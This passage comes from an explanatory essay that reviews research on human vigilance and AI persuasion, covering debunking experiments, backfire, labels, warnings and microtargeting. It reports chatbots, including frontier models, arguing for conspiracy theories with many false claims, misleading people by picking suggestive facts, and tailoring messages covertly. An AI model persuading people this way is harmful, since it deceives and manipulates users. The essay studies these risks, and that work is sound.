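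Mercier argues that humans became able to accept far more information because they became able to check it. He rejects the common picture of an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly learned to be suspicious. Other apes are more suspicious than we are. A chimpanzee will usually ignore a person who points to where something is, because chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another.

One objection is that these abilities evolved among people who knew each other, whereas modern audiences hear from strangers, including professional marketers. Mercier accepts the mismatch but thinks its effects are modest. He compares it to diet, where cheap calories are everywhere but even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10 percent. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because a small daily surplus is enough to make many people obese over the years, and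 small daily errors about whom to believe might add up in the same way.

### Four kinds of checking

In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviews the experimental evidence that people compare a message with what they already believe, evaluate the arguments for it, and judge the speaker's competence and benevolence. Some of the simplest experiments are with young children.

In a 2004 paper, Fabrice Clément, Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris tested how children judge an informant's competence and a claim's plausibility together. Children heard one informant make accurate statements and another make inaccurate ones. Most four-year-olds expected both to continue this way and trusted the accurate one. But they stopped believing that informant after being told something that contradicted what they had seen for themselves. Three-year-olds were less selective.

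Judging benevolence means asking whether the speaker wants to help or to mislead. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that children as young as three preferred information from a kind speaker over a nasty one. Children did not understand until about age four that someone described to them as a liar would say false things.

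The evidence that people evaluate arguments comes from puzzles with provable answers. In one puzzle, a married man is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at an unmarried man. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say we can't know without being told whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at an unmarried man, and if she isn't, a married man is looking at an unmarried woman. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people given this kind of argument change their minds quite easily, even when they felt sure of the wrong answer.

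These experiments show that the abilities exist, but they make the relevant cue unusually clear. The children knew who had been wrong or who was nasty, and the puzzle has a provable answer, unlike a dispute over immigration policy. Cues are harder to read outside the laboratory. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behavior, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. They recommend studying instead how people adjust their trust to the topic and the situation. For example, someone might trust a friend's opinion of Japanese prints except when the friend is selling one.

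### Vigilance is different from distrust and from accuracy

Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also watch where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. People can therefore be vigilant and still trust others a great deal. Trust may even improve vigilance, because people who deal with others learn whom to rely on. Harkness (2020), in a review of Mercier's book for the website UnHerd, describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at judging who deserved trust.

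A vigilant person can also be wrong very often. Suppose someone reads 95 true news stories and 5 false ones, and believes 60 percent of the true stories and 36 percent of the false ones. This reader is more likely to believe a true story than a false one, but rejects 38 true stories and accepts about 2 false ones. Believing everything would have given 95 correct judgments instead of about 60. Mercier thinks the main problem today is that people reject true information. He points out that people who refuse vaccines have also heard the accurate account and rejected it.

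The best evidence on how people judge news comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 67 papers. In these papers, 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news, mostly headlines. They rated true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations on average. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of a true story would exceed one of a false story about 79 percent of the time. People erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations. In the studies with individual data, about 80 percent of participants rated true news as more accurate on average.

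This strongly supports the premise that people can tell true from false, at least when someone asks them to. Being asked may have made participants think harder about accuracy than they do when scrolling through a feed. Most of the studies took their false stories from fact-checking websites. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as they appeared, and all three found that people were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much. So the slight bias towards skepticism may depend on which stories researchers choose.

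It is also unclear how well the result applies to AI. Pfänder and Altay note that false news tends to be more surprising, sensational and politically slanted than true news, and suggest that people often pick up on these features. But a language model can easily write a false claim in a dull, measured style.

### Evidence that people believe too easily

Some psychologists think that people believe a statement first and check it afterwards. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements about the meaning of words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star". A signal then indicated whether each statement was true or false. When the researchers distracted participants during the signal, the participants tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people automatically accept what they understand and need extra effort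 to reject it.

Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had a reason to care what a Monishna was. Later experiments used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and automatic acceptance disappeared. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, a philosophy paper, still defends Gilbert's side on the ground that people who take in information while distracted then use it as a premise in further reasoning. Sperber and colleagues do accept that people hardly check claims that don't matter to them, and may guess that such claims are true. This near-agreement between the two sides may matter more for mass persuasion than their dispute, because a persuader could make many claims that each seem too trivial to question.

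Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, makes a similar claim about lies in his truth-default theory. He argues that people presume honesty until something prompts suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from someone else. In a 2006 review of more than 200 experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly identified 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies. Levine considers presuming honesty sensible because most people are honest most of the time, but it also means that an occasional liar will usually succeed.

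Sperber and colleagues object that people couldn't notice a reason for suspicion unless they were already watching for one. The two views make similar predictions about a liar who gives no such reason. Pfänder and Altay suggest that the truth default may not apply to news, which many people distrust from the start. People therefore seem likelier to trust a chatbot if they treat it like a person they are talking to rather than like a newspaper.

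Repetition also makes claims more believable, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In the original experiment, published in 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate how true trivia statements seemed in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared every time, whether they were true or false, but not for the others. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made false statements more believable even to participants who knew they were false. Later studies found that the first repetition has the largest effect, and that asking people to judge a claim's accuracy when they first see it can prevent the effect if they know the subject. The effect is usually small, so repetition is more likely to make an implausible claim seem slightly more plausible than to convince anyone of it.

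Scams are a more serious problem for the claim that people are hard to fool. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. But scammers can prosper even when nearly everyone ignores them. If a scam message reaches a million people and one in a thousand loses $1,000, the scammer takes $1 million. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that some email scammers deliberately tell absurd stories so that only the most credulous people reply and the scammers don't waste time on anyone else. Chatbots could make long conversations with doubtful people nearly free, which would give scammers less reason to screen them out.

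### Can vigilance be real and deception still common?

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts much of Mercier's account but argues that vigilance still allows plenty of manipulation. It takes its example from Mercier, who writes that shoppers choosing between nearly identical toothpastes may reasonably respond to an appealing advertisement because the choice hardly matters to them. The review replies that others can exploit people who respond to minor cues, even for good reasons.

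Mercier replies that in the toothpaste case the company gains but the shopper loses almost nothing, and he expects people to be harder to persuade when a mistake would hurt them. According to the publisher's summary of *Not Born Yesterday*, he regards false rumors and quack medicine as failures of mechanisms that otherwise work well. He also argues that people who hold false beliefs have mostly rejected good information, so making them more suspicious would not help.

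These are good replies to the claim that people will believe anything. They are weaker against a persuader who needs to fool only some people, or only about some things. A predictable bug in people's vigilance is just as useful to a fraudster as general gullibility. The reply about the harm of being fooled also works less well in politics than in shopping. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who believes a false claim about tax policy suffers little from the mistake, even if it does the country a lot of harm when millions make it.

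### What people can check about a chatbot

The four kinds of checking don't work equally well on conversational AI.

Plausibility checks should hold up best, because they depend on what the listener knows, not on who is speaking. A chatbot won't convince people that their own street doesn't exist. But the checks are weak on unfamiliar subjects, where people have little to compare a claim with. A chatbot can also search a vast number of claims for ones that fit what the user already believes.

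Evaluating arguments takes time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, unrestricted AI systems made a checkable claim about every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to look each one up. People can still judge whether the case makes sense as a whole, but that judgment can be wrong if the claims behind it are false.

A chatbot's competence is difficult to judge because it writes equally well about things it gets right and things it gets wrong. People who speak fluently and precisely about a technical subject usually know something about it, but that cue is much weaker when fluent text takes almost no effort to produce. A chatbot's track record would be a better guide. Regular users can learn where it makes mistakes, though only on questions whose answers they eventually find out.

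Benevolence is even harder to judge. Customers know to be careful with a salesperson who earns a commission, but a chatbot earns none, and the interests of the company behind it may not be clear from the conversation. The speaker's reputation also provides less protection. People who lie to their neighbors risk their standing in the neighborhood, and Sperber and colleagues argue that this makes honesty worthwhile in the long run. But users of a chatbot rarely discover that it told someone else the opposite. AI companies do have public reputations, which journalists and researchers can damage by testing their products. This protects users of a well-known chatbot better than it protects people who receive messages from an anonymous account.

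In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposes that chatbots may get past people's vigilance without deceiving anyone, because their fluency, helpfulness and apparent lack of self-interest are real but don't mean what they would mean in a person. He calls these features "honest non-signals". Fluent expertise, for example, used to be a reliable signal because it was hard to fake. Maynard suggests that people look for reasons to doubt a message and provisionally accept it when they find none. He also suggests that people may rely on the AI system itself to check what it tells them, and that training systems to please users encourages flattery.

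The paper offers predictions for others to test, but no experiments. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, but the evidence so far leans slightly the other way. In the conspiracy experiments described below, people with more education were a little harder to persuade, and frequent AI users were clearly harder to persuade. Maynard also suggests that people may learn to discount AI as they learned to discount advertising, which fits the result for frequent users. But that result could also mean that more skeptical people use AI more often.

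### Do people notice when AI says false things?

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to fact-check what their human and AI persuaders said, and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the participant felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

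This is a serious problem for the premise that truth has an advantage. If listeners can't tell which claims are false, a persuader who is free to invent evidence has more arguments to choose from than one who isn't. However, these are correlations, and many of the false claims may have been errors of detail rather than lies. Participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so they couldn't be more cautious on that basis. Knowing might not have helped, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

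A more direct test is to have AI argue for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. It is the revised version of the conspiracy paper mentioned at the start under its earlier title. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. Their fact-checking system rated 91 percent of the theories false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0-100 scale.

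| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5 percent |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8 percent |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6 percent |
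| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1 percent |

Most of these systems were about as good at promoting false theories as at debunking them. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to support them, and belief fell by 14 points. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative when it supported the conspiracy. That finding is less secure because the debunking chatbot got better ratings in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments.

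These results are strong evidence against the idea that truth wins on average because listeners recognize it, but weaker evidence about how easily AI could convince a firm skeptic. Everyone in the experiments was undecided, with an average belief of about 55 in the first experiment, so they had little reason to find either side implausible. Mercier could fairly say that the experiments did little to test people's plausibility checks.

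Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 percent of participants moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share willing to post in favor of the theory fell by about 24 points, and the share willing to post against it rose by about 22. Conversations promoting the theory raised the share willing to post in its favor by at most 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims they repeat in public, because spreading falsehoods can harm their reputation. If so, false beliefs created by a chatbot may spread less than its effect on private opinion suggests.

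Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because it sometimes refused or argued against the theory instead. But accurate claims can still mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations where the claims were most accurate, the first two versions of GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by about 11 points. They could do this by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Someone who checked every statement would have found few errors and might still have been misled.

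Correction worked well in the first experiment. Participants learned in a second conversation that the chatbot had misled them, and they received a rebuttal of each of its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. They were open to good evidence, as Mercier would predict, but they needed someone who knew what the chatbot had said and was willing to correct it.

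## Resistance to unwelcome arguments

A listener who detects no lie and trusts the speaker may still reject an argument's conclusion. The skeptics' fifth premise is that people often do this through motivated reasoning, judging evidence partly by whether they like the conclusion it supports. If this tendency is strong, better arguments won't help an AI persuader much with people who don't want to agree.

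A refusal can have other causes, though. Suppose that Carla drives to work, and that a chatbot run by her city tells her a charge for driving into the center would reduce traffic. She rejects the claim. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Why Carla refuses | What might change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | She suspects that the city just wants the money | The same claim from someone with nothing to gain |
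| Prior beliefs | She has read about several charges that failed | More evidence, or better evidence |
| Motivated reasoning | She would have to pay the charge | An exemption for drivers like her |
| Reactance | She feels that the chatbot is pushing her | The same facts without the pressure |

*Reactance* is the urge to protect one's freedom to decide. It can make people reject an argument that they would have accepted from someone who left the choice to them. The reason someone resists an argument matters for AI persuasion, because a chatbot can easily supply more evidence or soften its tone, but it can't change what Carla would lose under the policy.

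Prior beliefs are the hardest of these to tell apart from motivated reasoning. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the charge would work, and that reports on such questions are right 80 percent of the time. After reading a report that says it would work, she should put the chance at

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 percent.

She therefore still thinks the report is probably wrong. A neighbor who started at 50 percent would end at 80 percent and think it is probably right. They disagree about the report's quality, although neither has reasoned badly and both moved towards its conclusion. A move away from that conclusion would be much harder to explain by prior beliefs, unless the reader thought that such reports were wrong more often than right.

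### The classic evidence for resistance

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper seemed to find that people move away from evidence against their views. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods for half of the students, so neither conclusion had the better method overall. Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was better done, and after reading about both studies, they said they had become more sure of their original view.

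In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to read arguments about gun control and affirmative action and to be even-handed. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They spent longer on opposing arguments, largely to find fault with them, and when they could choose what to read, they mostly chose sources they expected to agree with. These habits were strongest among students who knew a lot about politics, probably because they had more counterarguments ready.

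The most famous result came from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Students read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003, and some versions included a correction. The correction made conservatives more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons, which Nyhan and Reifler called a *backfire effect*. If such effects were common, a persuasive chatbot could hurt its own side by talking to opponents.

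All of these studies had weaknesses. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how much their opinions had changed, instead of measuring them before and after. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”*, Nyhan and Reifler's early sample was 130 college students, only a quarter of them conservative.

### Both sides move in the same direction

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2017) tested for backfire on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. In five experiments, more than 10,100 people read corrections on 52 issues chosen because they divided the parties, and no correction reliably backfired. In an earlier version with 36 issues, Wood and Porter had found backfire on one, again the Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when they worded the correction more simply, as the journalism institute Poynter (2016) reported.

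Corrections also worked on most issues for every political group. Beliefs moved significantly towards the facts on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). But people more readily accepted corrections that suited their politics, so motivated reasoning may still have had some effect.

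In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned which evidence about the death penalty people read and measured their attitudes directly. They did not find the polarization that Lord, Ross and Lepper had described. Coppock later collected many survey experiments in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). He found that persuasive messages usually moved Democrats and Republicans, or supporters and opponents of a policy, in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the two sides remained far apart.

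We would expect roughly this *parallel updating* if people weighed evidence sensibly from different starting points. In the example of the traffic charge, the report multiplies everyone's odds by four, whether they were doubtful or convinced. But the pattern doesn't prove that people reason well, since they could also move in parallel by all accepting a bad argument.

Knowing that their party's leader disagrees with an argument doesn't seem to make people less receptive to it. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They showed 4,531 Americans messages on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position influenced people, often more than the message did, but the message still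 moved them about as much as when they hadn't heard the leader's view. People apparently treated the two as separate pieces of information and added them up.

So party loyalty can outweigh an argument even when the argument still influences people. If an argument moves a voter 3 points toward its conclusion and the party leader's opposition moves them 5 points away, the voter ends up 2 points further from the conclusion than before. Without the argument, they would have ended up 5 points further away.

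The absence of backfire doesn't make the effects of campaigns any larger, because averages such as Kalla and Broockman's already include any voters who moved the wrong way. If an advertisement moves supporters and opponents by 1 point each, it moves the electorate by 1 point. But without backfire, the skeptic has one less reason to expect a stronger argument to fare no better than a weak one. Campaign messages may have moved opponents so little partly because they had little substance.

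One recent experiment fits this explanation. Earlier attempts to use facts to convince Republicans that American elections are honest had failed. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large amount of accurate and balanced information raised their confidence, including that the 2020 election was free from widespread fraud, and that the change lasted.

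### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In the 2024 debunking experiments mentioned earlier, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether past corrections of conspiracy theories had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons, so a standard fact sheet leaves most of those reasons unanswered. Belief in conspiracy theories had long seemed a clear case of motivated reasoning instead. On that account, people hold these beliefs because they satisfy a need, such as for certainty or for feeling special, so facts shouldn't change their minds.

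They therefore asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory in their own words and explain the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarized the theory, and the participant rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it above 50 and randomly assigned them either to three rounds of conversation in which the model argued against the theory, or to a conversation with it about an unrelated topic. The model received the participant's reasons at the start. The conversations took about eight minutes on average, and participants knew they were talking with an AI system.

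The published results were as follows:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief after the debunking conversation | 21.4 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Fall in belief after the unrelated conversation | 1.0 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Difference between the groups on the 0-100 scale | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |

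The effect appeared even when people cared about the theory. Belief that fraud had decided the 2020 election fell by 10.6 points, and belief in theories about COVID-19 fell by 11.8. Among participants who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by a smaller 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't mentioned also fell slightly.

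These results made the paper a turning point in research on AI persuasion, because they suggested that a persuader who could answer each person's reasons might succeed where standard messages had failed. They are still compatible with considerable resistance, since only 27 percent of participants in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, leaning against their theory. Costello and colleagues' later experiments, described above, found that chatbots can also promote conspiracy theories, so openness to evidence can also lead people to false beliefs.

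The exact figures need some caution. In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, warned in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied their screening rules consistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, with 2,044 participants in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported. The average fall in belief is still about 20 percent.

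Other experiments make it unlikely that the errors created the effect. Nyhan, whose work had made backfire famous, said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Members of the original team have also extended it to harder cases:

- **Prejudice.** Among 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, a debunking conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced that belief. It also improved attitudes towards Jews among participants who had started with unfavorable ones, as Rand's summary of *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* reports.
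- **Breaking news.** Researchers tested a chatbot days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and again soon after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, it could counter new theories too, although there were no years of published rebuttals for it to draw on.

### Do these results refute motivated reasoning?

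In the 2025 studies by Lin, Hackenburg and their colleagues, chatbots persuaded people mainly by presenting facts and evidence. Chatbots moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, and those told not to use facts were much less persuasive. In an AFP report carried by Vanguard, Rand said that the results "go against the dominant narrative in political psychology", which holds that people ignore facts that conflict with their identity or party.

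He is right to reject the strong version of the theory, in which people ignore unwelcome facts. But a weaker version, in which people accept unwelcome facts but give them less weight, could still be true. It would explain why the conspiracy believers who cared most about their conspiracy theory changed their beliefs least. But those people may also have known more about the conspiracy theory, and then their prior beliefs would explain the same result.

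*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports a similar exception. In the experiment, ChatGPT challenged false or unsupported beliefs common among Democrats or Republicans. Participants became less certain of nearly all of them, and 29 percent switched to a more accurate belief. But Republicans did not become less certain of their beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Motivated reasoning could explain this, as could years of hearing the opposite of ChatGPT's claims from sources they trusted.

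Goel also points out that a factual belief may be easier to shift than an attitude that depends on values. Someone can accept that immigrants commit no more crime than citizens and still think immigration is too high. The debunking experiments also weren't designed to isolate motivated reasoning. To do that, researchers would need to change how much people want a conclusion to be false while keeping their knowledge the same, as the exemption does in Carla's case.

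### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

People might resist more if they knew AI was being used to persuade them. Governments seem to expect some benefit from telling people, since the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. On average, the messages moved support by 9.7 points. Messages with the AI label were 1.0 point less persuasive than those with the human label, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more.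 They were almost exactly as persuasive as messages with no label.

Most participants believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Older people were a partial exception, as the AI label reduced persuasion among them by 3.1 points compared with the human label. The researchers chose issues on which few people had firm views, so labels might reduce persuasion more on abortion or gun control. They also described the AI model as an expert, which may have reassured readers.

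Some earlier studies found that people disliked messages labeled as AI-written. In one experiment listed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. But people can judge an argument unpersuasive and still be influenced by it.

The same gap limits what we can learn from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026). They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them, then to imagine that a campaign on the other side wanted to talk with them about it. The descriptions varied whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. The table gives the effect of each difference on seven-point scales.

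| Judgment | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a person (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| The contact threatens my freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| The contact is acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

People thought it wrong for a campaign to use AI, but they felt pushed mostly because of the aim to persuade. Reactance therefore seems to depend more on the speaker's aim than on whether the speaker is a machine. The use of AI also had no detectable effect on willingness to take part, so people who disapprove of campaign chatbots may talk with them anyway. Since nobody in the study had a conversation, the study can't show whether disapproval protects people once they start one.

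Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, measured people's attitudes after a conversation with a chatbot. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they had chatbots argue against participants' views on housing policy or on one of fifteen political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that AI systems can be told to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

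The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48 percent (interval 37 to 60 percent). The reduction was modest in absolute terms, at 1.8 points in the housing experiment and a little over 3 points in the other. The true percentage may be higher, because some people give less extreme answers when asked a second time, and a warning wouldn't prevent that part of the change. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

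This is much larger than the effect Gallegos and colleagues found for labels, most likely because a label identifies who wrote a message, while the warning gave people a reason to doubt it. That seems more like vigilance than reactance. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would try to move them. This should have made them feel more pushed, but they resisted no more than those who had read only the general warning. The comparison with labels is loose because the studies also covered different issues, and the warning study used conversations instead of single messages.

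Warnings could also make people resist accurate information. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether people who had read the warning could still learn from an accurate chatbot. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiments with a chatbot that debunked conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, so a warning that lowered trust in such a chatbot might make it less effective at correcting false beliefs.

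Someone also has to give the warning, and a campaign has little reason to warn the people it is trying to persuade. A law that requires only an AI label would probably not make up for the missing warning. Companies could show the warning in their own chatbots, but Orchinik and Rand's participants read it just before a single conversation. Users who saw it every day might stop noticing it, as they do with other everyday notices.

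## Microtargeting and personalized messages

Carla, the driver who rejected her city's traffic charge, might have accepted a different argument for it, and persuaders can use personal data to look for one. Campaigns have long made a handful of messages and used data about voters to decide who receives which (*microtargeting*). A language model can instead write a new message for a profile, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican. It can also adjust its argument during a conversation in response to what a person says, even if it knew nothing about them at the start. Both uses of a language model are forms of *personalization*.

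Most experiments have found that tailoring a message to its recipient adds little to its persuasiveness, whereas many warnings about AI persuasion assume a large effect. However, these experiments gave the persuader only a few facts about people it had never dealt with before.

### When tailoring helps

Tailoring helps only if different messages work best on different people and the persuader can tell which message suits whom. Suppose that half of the city's residents drive to work and half take the bus. The city has one message about shorter journeys and one about cleaner air, and they raise support for the charge by these amounts:

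| Audience | Shorter journeys | Cleaner air |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 4 points | 1 point |
| Bus passengers | 1 point | 3 points |
| Everyone | 2.5 points | 2 points |

If the city can send only one message, it should choose shorter journeys and gain 2.5 points. If it sends each group the message that suits it, it gains 3.5 points, which is 40 percent more. In general,

gain from tailoring = average effect of each group's best message − effect of the best single message.

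Personalizing messages gains nothing if the same message works best for everyone. Suppose a message about shorter journeys moved drivers by 4 points and bus passengers by 2, while one about cleaner air moved them by 3 and 1. Drivers would be easier to persuade, so the city might want to contact them first, but it would have no reason to send the two groups different messages.

Bad data can make tailoring worse than useless. In the table, someone who gets the wrong message moves by only 1 point. If the city's data put a share *q* of residents in the right group, the average effect is

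3.5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2.5q.

Targeting gains more than the 2.5 points from sending everyone the message about shorter journeys only if the data are right about more than 60 percent of residents. A city that guessed at random would gain 2.25 points. LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes an experiment on climate policy in which individually targeted messages were not uniquely persuasive, and badly matched ones lost more support than well-matched ones gained.

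Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that presidential advertisements worked about equally well on Democrats, Republicans and independents. Averages over many advertisements can hide differences in how groups respond to particular ones, though skeptics often take such results to mean that targeting can achieve little. In the table, the two messages move drivers by 2.5 points on average and bus passengers by 2, so the groups look almost equally persuadable, yet tailoring adds 40 percent. To find out whether tailoring works, researchers have to compare particular messages within each group.

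Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, tested microtargeting with five advertisements against Joe Biden during the 2020 campaign. The study showed some participants a random advertisement and used their answers to train a statistical model, which then chose advertisements for others. The advertisements it chose moved voters who had no party, but not partisans. A random advertisement is also a weak comparison, since a real campaign would at least use its best one.

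### Choosing among existing advertisements

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues set a harder test by comparing targeted advertisements with the best single one. According to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 people in the first phase read basic information about an immigration bill or universal basic income, and most also watched one of many video advertisements on the policy. The researchers used the responses to train a machine-learning model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person.

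In the second phase, more than 5,000 people each saw the basic information alone, the advertisement that had done best overall, one picked at random, or the one the model picked for them. The researchers also varied how many personal traits the model used, from one to four.

Targeting by a single trait, such as party, was about 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. That is a large relative gain, but on a small effect. If the best advertisement moves people by 2 points, targeting would raise this to 3.4. The gain also differed greatly between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

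Using more than one trait brought no further benefit. One likely explanation is that traits overlap. Someone's party is already a strong guide to their ideology and moral values, so adding these gives the model little new information.

Each trait a campaign uses to divide its audience leaves fewer people in each group to learn from. Suppose a campaign tests ten advertisements on 20,000 people, so that 2,000 see each one, and opinions on a 0-100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points. If it divides viewers by one trait with two values, each group has 1,000 people per advertisement, and the difference between two advertisements has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. With four such traits, there are 16 groups of 125 people per advertisement, and the margin of error grows to about 7.4 points. Advertisements rarely differ by that much, so the campaign would often pick the wrong one.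 A good statistical model can reduce this problem by using data from one group to make predictions about similar groups, but it can't eliminate the problem.

A campaign may gain more by looking for a better advertisement for everyone than by personalizing its messages. Stafford points out in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that advertisements differ from one another far more than personalized versions differ from standard ones.

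### Writing a message for a profile

A language model can write a new advertisement for each person instead of choosing from existing ones, but it still has to match the argument to the person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether GPT-4 could do this. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten personal details, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote each participant a message of about 200 words in favor of one of four policy positions.

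Some participants received a message tailored to one to nine of their real traits. Others received a message tailored to traits they didn't have, and others received one that GPT-4 wrote without any personal data. A control group read nothing. The researchers told GPT-4 to use the traits without mentioning them, so that readers wouldn't notice the tailoring. The table shows the effects compared with the control group, in percentage points.

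| Issue | Tailored to real traits | No personal data | Tailored to wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
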